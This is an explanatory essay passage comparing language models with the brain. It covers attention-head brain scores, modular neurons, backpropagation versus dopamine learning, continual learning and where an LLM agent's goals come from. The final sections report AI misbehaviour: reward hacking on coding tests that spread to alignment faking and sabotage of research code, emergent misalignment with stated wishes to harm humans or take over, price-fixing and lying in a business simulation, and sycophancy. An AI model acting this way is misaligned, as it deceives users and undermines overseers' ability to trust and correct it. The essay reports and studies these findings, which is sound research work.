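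A regression shows that a model contains information related to the brain's activity, but researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses that information. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) intervened on attention heads in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. Attention heads are the parallel copies of the attention step within each layer, and a large model has thousands of them.

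People completed a pattern by looking at seven icons in an order such as AAABAAA and picking the eighth, which here is B. The models were given words, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", after three solved examples. The human data came from an earlier experiment that recruited 25 people and recorded their eye movements and their electroencephalogram (EEG), the electrical activity at the scalp. Pinier and colleagues compared how similar the eight patterns were to one another in each attention head's activity and in EEG from the front of the scalp. The closer the match, the higher the head's brain score. They also estimated how much each head helped the model to answer. To do this, they copied the head's output from a run on an intact puzzle into a run on a scrambled one and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

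The two scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017. Pinier and colleagues then switched heads off in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from switching off the same number of random heads. Removing the heads that most helped the answer lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads, a peak reached when 12.5% of all heads were gone. For the most brain-like heads, the extra loss peaked at 12.8 points, when 24.5% were gone. The brain-like heads still contributed something, because removing them did more harm than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models.

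One common kind of brain-like head attended to the odd one out, such as the single B in AAABAAA. People also tended to look longer at that item. But removing 800 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically took it below 50%. This resemblance to human attention therefore had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

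The study covers only eight patterns and one averaged EEG measure, which may reflect how people inspected the icons as much as how they reasoned. When some heads were removed, others may also have compensated. Other evidence suggests that being brain-like does matter to a model's performance. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva trained models to predict brain activity poorly, and the models got worse at other tasks. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues selected units that respond more to sentences than to control text, a method neuroscientists also use on the brain. Pinier and colleagues report that these units were more brain-like than random ones and that the models needed them for language. The studies are compatible because they selected different parts and tested different abilities. Together they suggest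 that a brain-like part may or may not matter to the model, and that researchers can find out only by intervening on it.

### Shared organisation

A better case for a deep similarity comes from how each system divides up its work. The human brain uses partly separate networks for language, for formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, for physical reasoning, and for reasoning about other people. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the same division in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks made up of paired questions that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, a single number inside a feed-forward network, they computed

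importance = (activity on the original − activity on the variant) × effect of a small change in activity on the answer

A neuron scores high if its activity differs between the questions and the model's answer depends on that activity. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. A program that grouped the tasks by shared neurons alone largely recovered the four human domains.

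Han and colleagues also tested what the neurons do, which a regression does not. They replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with their activity on the variant question. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Language neurons were the most specialised. Replacing their activity lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by under 0.5% elsewhere. In GPT-2, an early model that could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. This counts against the idea that the groups merely reflect different vocabulary.

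One explanation for specialised brain areas is that they save energy, because only a few neurons need to be active at once. LLMs face no such pressure in training, so Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation arises instead because separate groups keep different computations from interfering with each other. If so, brains and LLMs would share this principle.

The principle describes how labour is divided, though, and reveals little about how each part does its job. An LLM that adds by rotating numbers around circles, as in the first section, could still keep arithmetic apart from language, as a brain does. The comparison with humans is also indirect, because Han and colleagues recorded no brain activity. They assigned many of their tasks to a brain network based on what researchers generally know about it, and they note that nobody has directly tested those tasks against neural responses.

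Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) go further in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic. They argue that a set of activity patterns in language models, which they call the J-space, works like the brain's global workspace. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and a small part becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once. A person can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the Anthropic team found the J-space patterns with a tool it built called the Jacobian lens, which measures a pattern's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes. This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words.

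This bears more closely on agency than a match in reading does, because deliberate planning in humans seems to need something like a workspace. But the likeness is in function, not mechanism. In the brain version of the theory, feedback loops between distant areas keep a thought active, and a standard transformer has no such loops except through the text it writes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, discuss the claim in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They wrote it after several rounds of exchanges with one of the paper's authors, and the paper changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is informed but not fully independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences.

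### Language areas and agency

Most brain-prediction studies examine the language network, which is a poor place to look for agency. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) cites evidence that this network does not respond to nonverbal tasks involving numbers, understanding actions or working out what others think. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) points out that formal reasoning relies on a separate system, the multiple demand network. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) describes people with brain damage who have trouble producing and understanding language but can still solve logic puzzles and reason about causes and social situations. Someone with severe language loss can still decide to make tea and then make it. An LLM could therefore match the language network perfectly and still lack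 what makes that person an agent.

Theories of agency depend on other capacities: valuing outcomes, choosing among actions, keeping to a plan and stopping a movement that has become a mistake. These involve the frontal cortex, the basal ganglia, the dopamine system and, for bodily needs, the hypothalamus. A regression on the language network includes none of them. The people in these experiments usually just read or listened, with nothing to gain or lose. Even in the social tasks of Han and colleagues, the model answers questions about what somebody else believes, feels or wants. A system could answer such questions well without having goals of its own.

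A more relevant experiment would record people's brain activity while they choose between rewards, wait for a larger one or abandon a plan, and give an LLM agent equivalent choices. If activity in some part of the model matched activity in the brain's valuation areas, researchers would need to disable that part and see whether the agent's choices changed.

Even that experiment would matter more to some theories than to others. On a consistent-choice theory, only the pattern of choices counts, so a system with nothing like a dopamine system could still be an agent. A belief-and-desire theory requires inner states that cause behaviour, but those states need not resemble human ones, and interventions are better evidence for them than correlations with brain activity. On a planning theory, a match would have to cover commitments that last for hours or days, which a recording of someone reading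 single sentences cannot capture. On a self-maintenance theory, even a perfect match with the whole cortex would not show whether the system does anything to keep itself in existence.

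## How does each learn, and when does learning stop?

Reading a sentence slightly changes a person's brain, and she may remember the sentence a week later, but processing the same sentence leaves an LLM's weights unchanged. The LLM did nearly all of its learning before anyone began to use it. This matters for agency because learning from the results of one's actions is one of the seven capacities on Chai and Railton's list.

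### From prediction errors to weights

In pretraining, the algorithm tries to reduce a single number, the loss. This is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) Σₜ ln P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens. Developers usually use the natural logarithm, ln, instead of log₂. Suppose that after "The doctor prescribed a course of", the model gives "treatment" a probability of 50% and "antibiotics" 20%. If the text continues with "antibiotics", the loss on that token is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If training raises the probability to 40%, the loss falls to 0.92. The probability given to "treatment" does not reduce the loss, although "treatment" would also have been a sensible continuation.

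To reduce the loss, the algorithm must compute how each weight affects it. It starts with the scores that the final softmax turns into token probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token was the right one. Here the slope is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for "antibiotics" and 0.5 for "treatment", so the first score should go up and the second should go down. Backpropagation works backward from these slopes, one layer at a time, to compute how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. A single backward pass does this for all the weights, even if there are hundreds of billions. The algorithm then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

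In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer and receives a reward R for it, so there is no correct next token to compare with. The policy-gradient method changes the weights in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log P(answer | prompt)

The second factor, which backpropagation computes, is the direction of change that most increases the probability of the answer. The baseline b is often the average reward for several answers to the same prompt. If the model writes four solutions to a maths problem and only one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and b is 0.25. R − b is then +0.75 for the right solution, which becomes more likely, and −0.25 for each wrong one, which becomes less likely. When R comes from a model of human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For maths and code, a program can instead check the result or run tests. Because the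 whole answer gets a single reward, a pointless step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

### Local changes in synapses

Synapses change mostly in response to what happens near them. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. The simplest version of his rule is

change in strength = η × activity of the sender × activity of the receiver

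where η sets the speed of learning. If neurons that respond to the smell of coffee often fire together with neurons that respond to the sight of a mug, the smell alone gradually becomes better at activating the second group.

*Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* describes the chemistry behind this. A molecule called the NMDA receptor lets calcium into the receiving neuron only when the sender's signal arrives while the receiver is already electrically active. According to one hypothesis, a large, brief rise in calcium strengthens the synapse, and a moderate, prolonged rise weakens it. But a rule like this strengthens connections whether or not the resulting behaviour helped the animal. Dopamine seems to provide some of the information about whether it helped.

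### Dopamine as a prediction error

The standard theory of dopamine comes from temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning. It holds that bursts and dips of dopamine signal the reward prediction error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the future reward the animal expects in its current situation s, r is the reward it receives now, and V(s′) is the future reward it expects in the next situation. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the animal adds a fraction α of the error to V(s).

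Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice with a value of 1, after which it expects nothing more. If it expected 0.4 after the tone, the prediction error is δ = 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the value of the tone rises to 0.46. The next time the tone sounds unexpectedly, it produces an error of 0.9 × 0.46 − 0 ≈ 0.41, where 0.9 is the discount factor γ. If no juice follows, δ is −0.46.

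Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons in macaques respond to errors in reward prediction. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55% to 80% of the neurons in those experiments fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not react to a fully expected reward. Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that animals learn to press levers or prefer places when researchers stimulate their dopamine neurons, and avoid places when researchers inhibit them. Dopamine could produce this learning by affecting how synapses change where the cortex connects to the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia.

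*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) is the main recent challenge to the standard theory, which predicts that an animal will learn more in an hour if it experiences more pairings of tone and reward in that hour. Burke and colleagues gave thirsty mice sugar water after a tone, with gaps of either 60 or 600 seconds between pairings. The mice with short gaps needed 94 pairings to learn and those with long gaps only 8.8, so both groups needed about the same total time. A third group had 60-second gaps but only six pairings a day, like the mice with long gaps. It learned as slowly as the first group, so the number of pairings per day doesn't explain the difference. Total learning time stayed about the same for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds, but not for gaps of an hour, when mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the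 predicted 1.3.

Burke and colleagues explain this with their own model, ANCCR, in which the animal learns backward from rewards. Each reward updates an estimate of how often the cue came before it, and Bayes' rule turns that into an estimate of how often a reward follows the cue:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

In this model, rarer rewards produce larger updates, so giving fewer rewards should make each one more effective. As predicted, mice that got sugar water after only half the tones learned from about 45 rewards, half the usual number. Burke and colleagues concede that a standard model approximately fits the behaviour if its learning rate is set to increase with the gap between rewards, but they consider this ad hoc.

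Qian and colleagues use results from a different task to argue that animals do predict forward, and *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that they overlooked how animals generalise between cues. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracks errors in predicting cues that have no value. Three experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* showed that stimulating dopamine neurons led rats to associate a cue with whatever followed it, without making the cue itself valuable. The evidence that dopamine helps animals learn from outcomes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it signals this particular δ.

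If the standard theory is roughly right, the brain and an LLM in training both learn from the gap between actual and expected reward, which for the LLM is R − b. Some versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback train a second network to estimate V and compute δ with the same formula. The brain and the LLM differ more in how the signal is then distributed. Backpropagation uses one reward to compute a separate adjustment for every weight, whereas dopamine spreads to large groups of neurons at once.

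### Does the brain use something like backpropagation?

A broadcast signal does not specify which of billions of synapses contributed to a success, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves this problem for artificial networks, but neuroscientists have long doubted that brains could use the same method. The standard algorithm alternates between a forward and a backward phase and sends errors back through exact copies of the forward connections, and nobody has found either arrangement in the brain.

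In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for teaching signals specific to individual neurons in six mice. They connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex to a striped image on a screen. Activity in one group of neurons turned the image toward a target angle, activity in the other turned it away, and the mouse got a reward when the image reached the target. So the researchers knew in advance how each neuron ought to change. They compared activity in the neurons' cell bodies and outer dendrites, the branches that receive feedback from elsewhere in the brain. As the image got closer to the target angle, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the first group and weak in the second, and this pattern reversed as the image got farther away. When the researchers suppressed these signals,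 the mice failed to learn the task.

Mark Harnett, who led the work, calls this the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex, according to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*. The signals reflected whether the error was rising or falling, while classical backpropagation uses the error itself, so this is not evidence of backpropagation in full. Francioni and colleagues also can't yet say where the signals come from, or how much they serve to change synapses and how much they contribute to ongoing computation.

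*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated cortex in which some cells represent the input and others carry errors. Every synapse changes by a local, Hebbian-type rule, without separate phases, and the network approximates backpropagation across many areas. The simulation shows that a cortex could learn this way, but the brain may well learn differently.

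### Words heard and tokens read

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or under 100 million by age 13. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 27 trillion words, or 300,000 times as many as a child at the top of that range hears by 13.

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train models on amounts of text closer to the amount of language a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 100 million words in one standard track and 10 million in the other, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers of the first round, led by Alex Warstadt, reported that the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests, which cover grammar and language understanding. For grammar at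 least, much of the text used in ordinary pretraining seems unnecessary. It probably matters far more for the factual knowledge and technical skills that people expect from an assistant.

The comparison with children is loose, however. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the standard tracks let a model go through its text ten times and set no limit on computing power. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computing power tended to do better. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was trained by filling in hidden words, which is not how children learn. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first round was of a kind children plausibly encounter. More realistic text might not help, since training on speech addressed to children does not consistently improve a model's grammar in English, French or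 German.

A common objection is that children learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of LLMs, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 50 times as much data as the largest LLMs get from text. This figure is hard to interpret because most of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and blind children also learn to talk. Pictures do help connect words with things, though. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a small model on 61 hours of video and speech from one child's head-mounted camera. Given a word and four pictures, the model picked the matching picture about 62% of the time. Progress on grammar has been slower, and no entry in BabyLM's 2024 track for text and images beat the organisers' baseline models.

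Touch and action are harder to supply to a model than pictures. A toddler who drops a spoon to see what happens chooses her own data, and a parent may name the spoon as the child reaches for it. The model trained on head-camera video learned from the results of the child's choices but made none itself. In BabyLM's interaction track, a small model learns from exchanges with a larger one, but it can still act only by producing text.

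### Learning within the context

People learn throughout life, and the synapses that process information also store what is learned. The weights of a deployed LLM normally stay fixed until its provider releases a new version. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the time between updates at weeks to months. One reason for the wait is that benchmark results, safety reviews and software tests all apply to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is the loss of this certification, not the computing time.

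The model can still adapt through its context, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt contains a dozen customer messages labelled A or B, with no explanation of the labels, the model can often label the next message correctly. This works partly because attention can find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copy what came after it. Copying helps the model predict text during pretraining, since documents are full of patterns that start early and continue. What the model learns this way lasts only while the examples remain in the context, and a new conversation begins without them.

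An LLM agent can save a lesson in a file. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the three places where a system can store what it learns. Weights are hard to change, but what they hold is stable and always available. Files are easy to write and easy for people to read, but the system has to retrieve the right one. The context is the fastest and the most short-lived. Some agents also store skills. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes programs for tasks it has worked out and reuses them later. When an agent summarises its work to save space, it may leave out the reason for an improvement and later undo it.

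### Learning without forgetting

The brain also seems to keep new memories apart from old knowledge at first. The hippocampus can record an event after a single experience, partly by strengthening synapses in a way that lasts. In an influential 1995 paper, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus then repeatedly reactivates the memory, especially during sleep, and that the cortex gradually absorbs it alongside what it already holds, a process called consolidation. The patient Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953, could hardly form new memories of events but kept many old ones.

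The theory explains the slow route by a problem that artificial networks have. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the first. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the same weights store both lessons. It also happens in LLMs. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a series of new tasks weakened models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the bigger ones lost more. Some of the loss may be only apparent, because in other experiments the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task.

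Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing a small sample of the old text into the new, which resembles consolidation. This kept forgetting close to negligible in models with up to 10 billion weights. Reinforcement learning also causes less forgetting than training on other people's answers. It strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to keep the model close to its existing behaviour, while outside examples can pull it much further away.

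Even single facts are difficult to add. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that taught Qwen3 models twenty facts one after another. A model can easily recite a fact it has just stored but has more trouble using it. For example, it might repeat that a clinic has moved to Elm Street but still give directions to the old address. After later updates, a model sometimes stopped producing an earlier fact, even though a trace of it remained in the model's probabilities.

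By 2026, several working research systems used test-time training, which changes a model's weights while it is in use. Hou and colleagues describe one that compresses earlier text into a small set of fast-changing weights, and another that trains parts of the model on the text it is reading. A third has the model answer a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it. This can improve results without outside feedback, but it can also reinforce a mistake the model makes often. *CLaaS* (2026) comes closer to learning from experience, because it updates the weights by policy gradient from feedback the model receives in deployment. *In-Cell Learning* proposes a solution to the certification problem, a method by which a model can go on learning while its released file stays the same, though one of the eight steps in its argument remains open.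 Periodic updates by the provider were still the normal practice.

### Learning from one's own actions

Chai and Railton see every action as a kind of experiment, because its outcome can contradict what the agent expected. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. By this standard, pretraining teaches an LLM nothing about the results of its own actions, because the text is already written and a wrong prediction doesn't change what comes next.

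Reinforcement learning changes the model through the results of what it writes or does, which is why the philosopher Patrick Butlin gives it a central role in his account of agency. But people generally choose the tasks and design the rewards. Wen (2025) argues in *The Missing Reward* that such systems still depend on human judgement even when they generate their own experience. This kind of learning normally ends before the model is released.

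After that, a bare model with fixed weights cannot learn from outcomes. A chat assistant can respond to a correction for as long as the correction stays in its context. If an LLM agent edits a program and the tests fail, it can read the error message, try something else, and leave a note for its next run. This meets Chai and Railton's definition of learning, which requires revised expectations but does not specify where the agent stores them.

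People can learn a skill from practice without remembering the practice. Molaison got better over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember having practised. An LLM agent with a notebook is in nearly the opposite position. It can have a full record of a hundred failed attempts and still begin the next one with the same weights it had for the first. Stored programs like Voyager's partly make up for this, but only for skills that the agent can write down as code. For other skills, the provider would have to train a new version on the records, and the agent that made the mistakes would not change until someone replaced its model.

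## Where do their goals come from?

The learning rules in the previous section describe how behaviour changes after a reward, but not what makes something rewarding. Sugar water rewards a thirsty mouse because mice evolved brains that respond to it that way. An LLM in training gets its rewards from a developer, who could reward almost anything. Most theories of agency begin with an agent that already wants something, so they leave open whether it matters how the agent came to want it.

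### From hunger to considered aims

People don't have to learn to want food. In 2011, Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to switch on one type of neuron in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice, and the mice began to eat voraciously within minutes, without any training. Thirst, pain and cold also move people to act without any teaching. So do some social drives. Babies seek contact, and young children already care whether others approve of them.

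Experience then gives value to things that had none. A child who helps in the kitchen gets praise and something to eat, and she may come to enjoy cooking for its own sake. At thirty she may read about farming, think it over for months and give up meat, although she still likes the taste. Her considered aim conflicts with one of her appetites.

Chai and Railton point out that humans revise their final goals as well as the plans that serve them. They attribute this to the need for flexibility. Wired-in responses take little thought and work well in familiar conditions, but they make it harder to adapt when conditions change. Children also show independent judgement early: from the age of three or four, those in a range of cultures begin to resist adults' requests that they consider harmful or unfair.

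### Four sources of an LLM agent's goals

An LLM agent also behaves as if it had goals. These come from human text, post-training rewards, a document describing the character the developer intends, and the prompt. Whether they amount to real desires, and whether real desires need a living body, are separate questions.

Human text is full of people who want things, and to predict what they will do, a model must keep track of what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story finished by a Claude model that had only been through pretraining. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference.

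The goals of fictional characters can also appear in an assistant. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with a thought about not revealing its "secret goal", the model gave that goal as making paperclips, the standard goal of dangerous AI systems in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this.

Post-training rewards seem to act largely on preferences the model already has. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences among 64 activities before and after post-training. They were highly correlated, but the post-trained model consistently ranked harmful activities lower. Rewards can also encourage behavior that nobody intended. Researchers partly blame reinforcement learning from human feedback for sycophancy,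 the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after many users complained of flattery.

Anthropic describes Claude's character in a document called a constitution. Training on such a document can shape a model even without examples of the behaviour it describes. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Answering in German is much simpler than being honest under pressure, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn some behaviour from descriptions alone.

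The prompt gives the task, such as buying a cinema ticket, but usually doesn't specify how to do it. In one simulation, the operators asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The prompt set the profit goal, but the willingness to lie for it came from somewhere in the model's training.

People start with drives and develop considered aims out of them, whereas an LLM is exposed to considered aims in human writing before it receives any reward.

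### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks this difference should give LLMs very different motives from a system that learned the way a brain does. He starts by dividing the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up over 90% of the brain. Byrnes thinks it starts with no useful knowledge and learns everything within a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reflexes and sends the rewards that train the learning subsystem. It makes pain bad, makes food good when the body needs it and, through social instincts, makes some kinds of human contact good. This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says neuroscientists who have considered it disagree about it.

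In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that people imitate others only when they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire always comes from rewards from the steering subsystem. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. Your brain also can't learn which commands to send to your legs just by watching a skateboarder. It has to learn both to predict what it sees and to control its muscles, and there is no simple translation from one to the other.

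In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what a person would write, and those predictions directly become the model's own writing. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". It lets the model imitate people without any desire to do so.

Byrnes concludes that LLMs and brain-like AIs act competently for different reasons. An LLM produces a clever step in a plan mostly because people would write something like it in similar circumstances, and human-like desires and habits come along with the behaviour. A brain-like AI, which nobody has yet built, would take the same step because it served a plan that past rewards had made attractive. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing gets people ice cream, but it would have no reason to join the queue unless it already wanted ice cream. It could learn all about kindness in the same way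 without becoming kind. Byrnes expects it to treat people as obstacles or resources unless its designers write a reward function that makes kindness attractive in itself, which nobody knows how to do.

One objection is that children absorb much of their culture without being rewarded for it. It draws on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that people acquire some of their basic mental tools from the culture around them. If children could pick up kindness the way they pick up grammar, human motives would depend less on innate drives than Byrnes thinks. He replies that in every culture someone has thought of being mean, so being kind is always a choice that reflects what a person wants. This seems right about kindness but less convincing about accents, which children pick up from their friends, apparently without choosing to. Byrnes allows that the motive may be unconscious, which makes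 his general claim about imitation hard to test.

### Does reinforcement learning change the picture?

Byrnes estimates that imitation explains 99% of what makes an LLM competent, and post-training only 1%. To illustrate this, he makes up probabilities that a model will produce a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If every doubling of the probability counts as one bit of progress, pretraining contributes log₂ 10⁴⁷ ≈ 156 bits, about 95% of the total, and the later stages contribute log₂ 300 ≈ 8 bits.

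But this measures how much each stage narrows the possible outputs, not how much it shapes the model's motives. If a pretrained model could continue a conversation equally well as an honest adviser or as a con man, one bit would be enough to decide between them. Post-training could therefore add little to a model's competence and still largely determine its aims.

Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions can be checked is more worrying than training on human feedback. He imagines a pretrained model whose behaviour is a mix of lasting niceness, niceness that ends when there is a chance to betray someone, and incoherence or bad temper. Training on human feedback removes most of the incoherence and bad temper. It can't separate lasting niceness from treacherous niceness, since they look the same in training, so their ratio stays roughly as it was in human text, where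 lasting niceness is far more common. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards success by any means. Byrnes expects it to increase the treacherous share, and he cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did.

So the growth of reinforcement learning weakens his claim that LLMs have broadly human motives, as he acknowledges. His argument about today's LLMs already includes the reply that models absorb human motives along with human text. The remaining dispute is over how much these motives survive heavy reinforcement learning.

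Developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025. Marks and colleagues did not get the impression that human-like characters became a worse guide to how assistants behave that year, but they report no measurements. They also cite conflicting evidence on whether post-training teaches models anything fundamentally new. In one study, LLMs struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data. In another, small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

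Marks and colleagues consider it plausible that much more post-training would create goals that don't belong to any human-like character. For example, if a developer rewards an assistant for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. Each character could be sincere and have no interest in engagement, while the system as a whole pursued it.

### How training selects a persona

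According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a great many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example works like a piece of evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. In its simplest form, this is Bayes' rule applied to two possible characters:

new odds (malicious : honest) = old odds × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | honest)

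Suppose the odds of malice start at 2 to 98, and the model is then trained to answer an innocent request for code with a program full of security holes. If a malicious programmer would write such a program half the time and an honest one 1% of the time, each example multiplies the odds by 50. One example makes the odds about even, and a second raises the probability of malice to 98%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers would be about equally likely to write it, and the odds would hardly change. These numbers are invented. Marks and colleagues think that a strict version of this view, in which fine-tuning only updates such odds, is probably too strong.

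The best-known evidence for their account is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they trained several models to give coding answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The models then behaved badly in response to general prompts unrelated to code, and some of their answers expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, had no such effect, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change. Developers now use this result in inoculation prompting, where they explicitly request the bad behaviour in the training prompts so that it no longer suggests a bad character.

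Researchers have also looked for the character inside the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Switching on one feature artificially, a technique known as steering, pushed the original model toward misalignment more effectively than switching on any other. In pretraining documents, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on user prompts that try to get around safety training by redefining who the assistant is. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

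*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) extended this work to four open-weight models. Training on misaligned answers strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering in the other direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

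The search finds text that resembles the features, but it doesn't show that a model trained without those stories would be immune. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* emphasises a different process, in which narrow fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible, since Vetter and colleagues found that villainous features grew stronger while assistant features grew weaker.

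In these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples deliberately. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar spread in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, for example by passing the tests without solving the problem. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the models went on to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to accept their training goals, and sabotage work, including the code of the research project studying them. Rewarding this narrow habit changed what the models did even in situations where cheating at code would gain nothing. This supports Byrnes's worry about rewarding success by any means. But the persona account also predicts a general shift toward bad conduct if cheating is evidence of a dishonest character.

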